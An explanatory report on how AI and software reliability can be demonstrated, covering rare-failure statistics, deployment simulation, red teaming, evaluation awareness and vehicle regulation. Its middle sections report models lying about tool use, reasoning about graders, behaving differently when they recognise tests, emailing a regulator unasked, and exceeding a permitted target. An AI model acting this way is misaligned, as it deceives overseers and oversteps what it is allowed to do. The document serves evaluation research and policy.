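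*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain are rarely triggered, and fixing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one.

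They also warned about the problem of *q*, though not by that name. Test cases have to be statistically representative of real inputs, and there was no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Engineers didn't know how to measure how demanding an environment was. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is very difficult.

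Aircraft do get certified, of course. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, explains how, starting from the fact that all the aircraft of one type together fly about a billion hours, while tests cover perhaps 100,000. Let *c* be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and *f* the chance of failure in each hour if it does have some. The probability of getting through *n* hours without a failure is then:

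*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays the same. If close scrutiny of the requirements, code and development records justifies 90% confidence that the system has no faults, the chance that it never fails in service is at least 90%, however long it is used.

Without prior confidence in the software, a run without failures supports only a short prediction. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate that a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failure. With 95% prior confidence, the same *n* hours make it likely that the system will run for another 10*n* without failure. In aviation, 10,000 hours of testing can therefore support the first 100,000 hours of service, when few aircraft are flying, and those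 hours then support the next period.

This seems like the right way to release AI systems gradually, but those systems may not qualify for the tenfold multiplier. The prior confidence comes from understanding why the software works, and engineers can't yet understand why a trained model works. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to surround the model with simpler parts that engineers can assure in the old way.

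The numbers for cars are smaller but still large. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive just under 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in 2016 and got about 275 million. A thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take almost six years to cover that distance, and all of them would need to run the same software throughout.

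Matching human drivers' safety may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then the head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, when the country had about 3,200 road deaths a year. They suggest a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Showing that driverless cars are 100 times better would take the same thousand cars almost 600 years.

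Less serious crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so a company can compare its rate of them with the human rate far sooner. It then has to assume that a car with fewer minor crashes also causes fewer deaths. That is plausible for a careful human driver, but less obviously so for a machine that may fail in ways people don't. The mileage is also evidence only about the conditions in which the cars drove, so three hundred million miles on dry city streets would leave driving in snowstorms untested.

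### Making the tests resemble use

A developer often knows that its tests have the wrong mix of cases, and it can correct for that by reweighting the results. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 900 questions in English and 100 in Portuguese. The chatbot gets nine of the English questions and four of the Portuguese ones wrong, so its overall failure rate is 1.3%. But the developer expects half of the chatbot's users to write in Portuguese. So it weights each question by its language's expected share of use divided by that language's share of the test, which is about 0.56 for English and 5 for Portuguese. The nine English failures then count as 5 and the four Portuguese ones as 20, for a failure rate of 2.5%.

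The correction makes the result less precise, because most of it now depends on just 100 questions. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 tests are only about as precise as 360 tests with the right mix. If there had been no Portuguese questions, the company couldn't have reweighted for them, because that would have meant dividing by zero. Reweighting can't make up for a kind of case that is missing from the tests, only for one that is scarce, so it doesn't reduce *q*.

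Reweighting also fails when the right answers change, because it corrects only for changes in which questions people ask. Suppose a new tax law takes effect on 1 January and users keep asking the same questions in the same proportions. Every weight is 1, so the reweighted score is the same as in December, even though the chatbot is now giving last year's answers. To find this failure, someone has to write a new answer key.

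A developer can take its test cases from real use instead of correcting an unrepresentative test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using tools. After release, the team ran the same grader on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts had been.

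Across three GPT-5-series releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay at the previous model's level. But they were better in eight of the eleven categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the categories a developer most needs to know about.

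The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked, and OpenAI can probably fix much of that mismatch.

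In the same study, the team checked about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. This ruled out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of cases. That bound is nearly seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because the team assumed that its audit would reliably catch only problems that appeared at least ten times, and it allowed for up to ten new kinds. At 100 million replies a day, a new kind of misbehaviour just below the bound could still occur nearly 3,000 times daily.

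The ChatGPT sample also left some use untested, because it excluded business customers, outside developers who reach the model through its programming interface, and any conversation with an attached file. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They add that old conversations may not reveal the risks of a model with new abilities, because nobody was using those abilities at the time.

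### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Some failures are so rare that a test can miss them even when it includes the right question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models with safety training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely words. When it answered each one 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

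Running every prompt 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues applied reweighting to the answers. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. As with the Portuguese questions, this works only if the copy can produce every answer that the original can. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting, and could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead, and keeps shifting computation towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure.

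Reichherzer and colleagues made failures more common by reversing a model's safety training. Their main example is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write code that compares passwords without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs, neither the original model nor the retrained one typically failed, so the team couldn't tell by counting failures that the training had helped. Instead, they shifted the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction from training, measured failures where they were frequent, and extrapolated to estimate the retrained model's failure rate. Their estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate for 37 of 41 targets, and they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 graded runs.

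All of these methods require a developer to name the failure and choose the prompts first, and the results depend heavily on which prompts it chooses. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A developer therefore also needs to know how bad the worst of millions of untried prompts will be.

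Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from a small test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability *p* that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which may be tiny even if no answer has shown that behaviour yet. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. If *S* is the share of prompts that score above ψ, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums, which engineers also use for floods) suggests that among the highest scores:

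ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to those ten points and extend the line. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for ψ.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If, as the method assumes, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the chance will be about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore predict failures in wider use from a test in which nothing went wrong.

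Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average miss was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores. These forecasts are good enough to warn a developer, but probably not to justify a release on their own.

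Most of those forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. Angell and colleagues instead used their estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. From 30% of their reworded requests, they predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the random split will have put many rewordings of the same request on both sides, which makes the test easier than predicting risk in a real release.

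The forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same mix, and that the line stays straight well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the second assumption only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and they didn't study changes in the mix. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that deliberate attacks, or a model that has learned the wrong goal, can make rare failures much more common in use than in testing.

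In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They show that a rare kind of prompt is enough to cause this. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were attacks optimised to make the model reveal a password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line then described only the ordinary prompts, while the worst case came from an attack. No forecast based only on common prompts can do better if a model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

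Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the line fits. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. With gentler training on the toxic prompts, the error fell by a factor of about three. They warn that a model may learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, and they recommend checks that are not used in training. Their method also needs examples of the rare prompts to train on, which a developer could already include in its tests.

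## Testing a model in conditions it has not met

Developers can test a model in situations that differ from its training in known ways, though they can't test it in every situation. They can keep one hospital's data out of training and test the model on it, reword instructions, break the tools an agent depends on, subject the model to attacks or replay real conversations. Each method covers some uses that ordinary tests miss. But capable models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one, which weakens most of these methods.

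The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by more than a hundred experts with support from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evaluation gap". Tests often fail to predict real performance because scores are inflated or test conditions differ too much from real ones, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary, notes that performance also drops in unfamiliar languages and cultures. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

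### Holding out a site, a device or a year

A random split of the data puts the same hospitals, devices and months into both training and testing. A stricter test keeps a whole condition, such as one hospital, out of training. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) applies this stricter test to a system that locates people in old mines, where satellite signals don't reach. A smartphone measures small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, and a model matches them to a stretch of tunnel.

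On a scale from 0 to 1, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on an unseen device, and by 0.41 compared with a test on an unseen person. This was partly because each example was a 14-second window from a longer walk and the windows overlapped, so the random split put nearly identical windows in both the training and test sets.

The team returned to one mine 34 months later with a phone that hadn't existed during training and a person whose recordings were not in the training data. They had trained the same configuration 299 times, and 95% of those models reached a precision of at least 0.39 on the 42 tunnel sections that were still accessible. That is 16.5 times the chance level, but still too low to reliably guide someone lost underground.

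Platte and colleagues judge a system by that 5% quantile rather than by the average, because a company releases one trained model, which might be a bad one. In one of their configurations, training went either well or very badly. The average passed comfortably, but the 5% quantile was less than a tenth of the chance level.

A developer can only hold out conditions it has data for. It may also be unable to tell which change made the model perform worse. Here the phone, the person and the date all changed at once, and the team couldn't rule out that the new phone's sensor caused some of the drop in performance. It's hard to know what has been held out from a general-purpose model trained on much of the internet, so events after training ended are probably the safest choice.

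After release, developers often notice a shift in the inputs long before they learn the right answers. They can use old labelled data to estimate how the shift affects the model's performance, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the method suits the cause of the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When customers had really become less active, reweighting the old data estimated the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) with an error of 0.01. When a database fault had recorded active customers as inactive, the error was 0.16, worse than assuming that nothing had changed. A method designed for recording faults had an error of 0.05 for the fault but 0.41 for the real change.

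### Rewording the task and breaking the tools

Developers can also vary the test conditions themselves. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks: GAIA, which involves web research and files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They ran every task five times unchanged to measure consistency. To measure robustness, they reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and altered details such as date formats and data field names. They then divided accuracy under each change by ordinary accuracy, capping the result at 1.

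To measure consistency, let *p* be the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that solves every task in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1. Both agents are 80% accurate, but only the second agent's users can learn which tasks to give it.

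Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools and altered formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, and some models handled it much better than others. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely on average. On GAIA, however, they got no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, an ability a system needs to hand doubtful cases to a person.

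Despite these results, capability and reliability may still be related. By the formula, an agent that is 95% accurate must have a consistency of at least 0.81, so the problem is smaller for tasks that agents almost always solve. The newest models also committed far fewer rule violations, such as changing a booking without authorisation, but the overall score doesn't count these. For harder tasks, though, a buyer can't infer reliability from a rising accuracy score.

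The study used only one software setup per task set, and its newest models predate GPT-6 Astra. A more important limit for unfamiliar situations is that none of its changes altered the meaning of the task. An agent could handle every change and still fail when a customer asks for something the airline's rules don't cover.

### Sending in attackers

In red teaming, people or other models deliberately try to make the system misbehave, and the developer measures how often they succeed. Attackers adapt, so red teaming can reach situations that no fixed list contains.

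Testing a model in unfamiliar conditions works best when the attackers are unfamiliar too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Half of the prompts in these tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. In a separate test, attackers could adjust their approach over several turns. OpenAI gave them *n* attempts and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood all of them.

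OpenAI reports that average resistance to indirect prompt injections, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 18. But if each attempt were independent, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker of the kind OpenAI trains its models against, so this figure is weaker evidence of how well the agent would resist a new kind of attacker.

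Red teaming can't show how often a failure will occur in ordinary use, because the attackers choose the hardest cases. They also look for harms that somebody has already thought of, so they can miss others. For example, an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon is unlikely to notice that the model gives poor tax advice in Portuguese.

### Simulated workplaces and automated audits

When developers test an agent that edits files and sends messages, they simulate the systems it would use, because connecting an unreleased model to live ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the response to each command. A third model, the judge, compared real and simulated sessions and chose which was real. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session,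 a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence about how Astra behaves when coding at OpenAI, but a hospital's records system would need its own simulation, and most hospitals don't have thousands of logged agent sessions to build one from.

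Automated audits can test a model without using logs. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts with a short "seed" instruction, such as to test whether the model will help cover up fraud. An auditor model then invents a scenario, plays the users and makes up the tool responses, often over dozens of turns. A judge model scores the transcript for deception, sabotage and other kinds of misconduct. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, takes a description of a single behaviour and generates many scenarios to estimate how often the model behaves that way.

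Audits can test a wide range of behavior with little effort. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions with Claude Mythos Preview and scored them on about 30 measures, according to *Overview*, a summary of that model's system card. The model did better than earlier models on nearly all the safety measures. It is less clear what such scores measure. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, ranked models by how often they misbehaved in ordinary conversations from a public dataset. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

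This could mean that everyday lapses are a good guide to rare and serious ones, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday lapses, in which case a good score is weak evidence about sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right, so a regulator should ask for the separate scores as well as the overall one.

### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's "production evaluations" of December 2025, a model replied to real users' past messages, so nobody had to imagine what users might do. Williams and colleagues based their 2026 forecasts on the same approach.

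The replays also predicted change better than OpenAI's usual tests. Williams and colleagues used them to predict the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7, about as many as guessing would get right.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so it is of little use for predicting how a model behaves when it works alone for hours. An outside auditor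 of agents would need access to the developer's data or a much better public dataset.

### Models that recognise a test

During tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it, and added, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They can measure it by searching a model's reasoning and answers for such remarks, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, which may overstate the problem because the model might not have wondered without being asked.

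Needham and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine leading models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best area under the curve in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, where 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts and got values from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model families, the newest model scored highest.

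These numbers depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's awareness by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between their best and worst models. The numbers also depend on which model wrote the real conversations, because every judge found Claude's more natural than the others'. Replaying conversations with a new model didn't remove this effect, even when the researchers regenerated several turns.

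Williams and colleagues compared tests with real use for one model, GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of transcripts with each sign of awareness.

| Source of the transcripts | Model calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
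| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing homework or trying out the model for fun. A model that behaved well only in conversations it judged to be tests would pass nearly all of these tests but behave well in about one real conversation in twenty.

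There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that recognising a test made the model less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. A model may also behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing in the simulation has real consequences.

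The system cards of 2026 show the problem growing. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year, the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo thought its tests could provide little evidence, according to a passage from the card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In about 29% of audit transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to *Overview*. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did.

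GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it can be to interpret a good result. After a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the scenario was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs.

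Both facts can be true of a model that has really improved. A model can think about a grader without deceiving it, and Astra also did better in the simulation of ordinary coding tasks. Still, the 0% is weak evidence on its own. OpenAI revised the system card six days after release to add that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. According to the same card, Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If later models mention tests less often, they may still notice them just as often.

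### Making tests harder to recognise

The most direct remedy is to make the test more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured realism by showing a model one Petri audit and one real conversation and asking which looked more real. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit 50% of the time. Standard audits were picked 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5.

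The team then had the auditor draft several versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticised whatever looked artificial, the auditor revised its drafts, and the copy picked the most realistic one. The win rates rose to 26%, 7% and 6%. For coding tasks, the team placed the model inside the software that real users run, such as Claude Code, with the usual system prompt and tools. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

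More realistic audits also found different failures from standard ones. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests, but it complied more often when a plausible boss asked for the same harm as part of routine work. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in standard audits included drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and these largely disappeared in less extreme scenarios. A developer using only standard audits would have focused on the wrong problems in both models.

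The more realistic audits drifted from their instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. When the team used the same computing power for longer audits instead, they found more worrying behaviour but in less believable scenarios. Even the improved audits of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were judged less realistic than real conversations more than 90% of the time.

Some of the remaining difference between tests and deployment may be impossible to remove. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's awareness of being tested that comes from an artificial environment from awareness that comes from the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind. But if nobody yet lets models do a particular dangerous job, a model given that job has good reason to suspect a test. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* goes further and argues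 that a test has to be safe while useful deployment can't be entirely safe, so a clever enough model could always look for that difference.

*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* points out that a model could pass tests without recognising them, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when it was confident that the situation was real. Both arguments concern a model that is deliberately hiding an aim, and more realistic tests may never be enough against such a model. A model that is merely more careful when a prompt looks like an exam is a much easier problem, and realism should help a lot there.

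Researchers can also test a model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles) during tests but not in deployment. Adding a fixed set of numbers, called a "steering vector", to the model's activations suppressed its awareness of being tested and made it act during tests as if it were deployed.

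Steering is promising because it doesn't rely on the model's honesty. But the researchers had built the hidden habit themselves, so they knew what deployed behaviour should look like. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, so the result can't be checked in the same way, and steering might change other behaviour too. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial models. Asking the model directly needs no such access, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether models answer honestly.

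### What a rule could require

A rule could require tests in held-out conditions chosen by someone other than the developer. For a sepsis model, the regulator might pick two hospitals after training ends. For a general-purpose model, it might pick a language, a set of tools or a team of attackers. The developer would report the worst result as well as the average, since an average can hide a hospital where the model doesn't work.

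A rule could also require test sets to be secret or regularly refreshed. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating tests from templates, so that an evaluator can rename data fields, reorder responses or change how often tools fail. This also makes it harder for agents to look up the answers online. But secrecy makes errors in a test harder to find. Outside researchers could discover errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the tasks were public. A regulator that keeps a test secret should at least have a second team check the answers.

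Disclosure would be cheaper than either. A developer could list the users, languages, tools and lengths of task that its tests covered and the ones they left out. For each important test, it could also report how often the model recognised that it was being tested, how often it mistook real use for a test, and how these rates were measured. If a developer reported that its model identified 99% of the tests as tests, but also 5% of real conversations, readers could judge how cautiously to treat the results. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for evaluations to be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, and these figures would make that expectation more concrete.

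Developers with access to real conversations could also publish forecast rates before release and the actual rates afterwards. OpenAI has shown that this is feasible for chat. It is harder for agents, and a company releasing its first product has no old conversations to replay.

### When the required test becomes the target

The usual objection is that developers will train for whatever test the law requires, so scores will rise and the test will stop measuring what it used to. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. Developers also recognise the danger. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, for example, has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the name for this effect.

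Fresh tests partly solve this problem, because a developer can't train a model for a hospital that the regulator hasn't chosen yet. But the developer can still learn something from every score it gets back, so limiting the number of attempts would help. So would requiring developers to state which tests they built before training and which afterwards, as OpenAI did when it revised the Astra card.

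Training for a test is also less of a problem when the test closely resembles real use. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in a model working on long tasks inside the company, and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. It would be good for a rule to make companies train their models on realistic versions of past accidents, even if the scores become less informative about accidents that haven't happened.

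The objection is most convincing for awareness rates. If a law capped how often a model may mention being tested, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model not to mention it. The model would still recognise the tests, and evaluators would lose one of the few signs that it does. A law should therefore require developers to report these rates but set no pass mark for them.

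## Limiting where a system may act, and what it does at the limit

A developer that can't show its system behaves well everywhere can limit where the system acts. The developer declares the conditions in which the system is meant to work, has the system detect when it leaves them, and gives it a safe action to take when it does. Such limits can reduce *q*, the share of real use that nobody tested. Driving regulators have relied on this approach for years. It works best when the limit is simple, such as a street or a time of day, and much less well when the system needs judgement to notice it has reached the limit.

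### The three steps in driving law

Engineers call the declared conditions the operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as the conditions a system is specifically designed for, including limits on weather, place and time of day. For example, a company might declare that its vehicles will drive only in one city district, in dry weather, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Under earlier European Commission guidance, the system must recognise whether it is inside its declared conditions and operate only there.

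At the boundary, the car needs a fallback. Under the EU regulation, it can slow down, consult a remote operator (who may advise the car but not drive it) or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends with the car stopped in a stable state.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised only if it can drive itself "safely and legally", and the authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances it may do so. If the design relies on a person to take over, the car must warn that person, give them enough time to take over, and handle the situation safely if they don't respond. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, and the government has been aiming to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

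On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it should take effect in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had said the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this version. A parallel version covers countries such as the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of these countries decides whether to adopt the rules and has to give a reason if it doesn't.

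The UN rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. They also leave the choice of fallback fairly open. Drafting notes collected by GlobalAutoRegs list stopping in lane, pulling onto the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible endings. This flexibility makes sense because a car stopped in a motorway lane may be in more danger than one that continues to the next exit. But it means the best fallback can require the car to keep driving for a while in conditions it wasn't designed for.

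A person may not be able to take over when a system reaches its limit. In October 2026, four countries and a road safety group proposed that a car should abandon a handover and stop safely if the person isn't fit to take control, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a similar manoeuvre when the person doesn't take over.

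US federal law doesn't require approval before an automated car goes on the road. Companies certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates when something goes wrong. Some states require permits. California, for example, makes companies declare the conditions in which their cars are meant to operate and certify that the cars can't drive themselves in any others.

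### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 22 September 2025, one of its taxis in Atlanta slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The school district in Austin, Texas, where cameras on the buses record passing cars, then reported 19 similar incidents.

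Waymo traced the problem to software that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then keep going. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had updated with a fix by 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

Government Technology reports that five of the 19 incidents in Austin came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the violations in 2026. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January.

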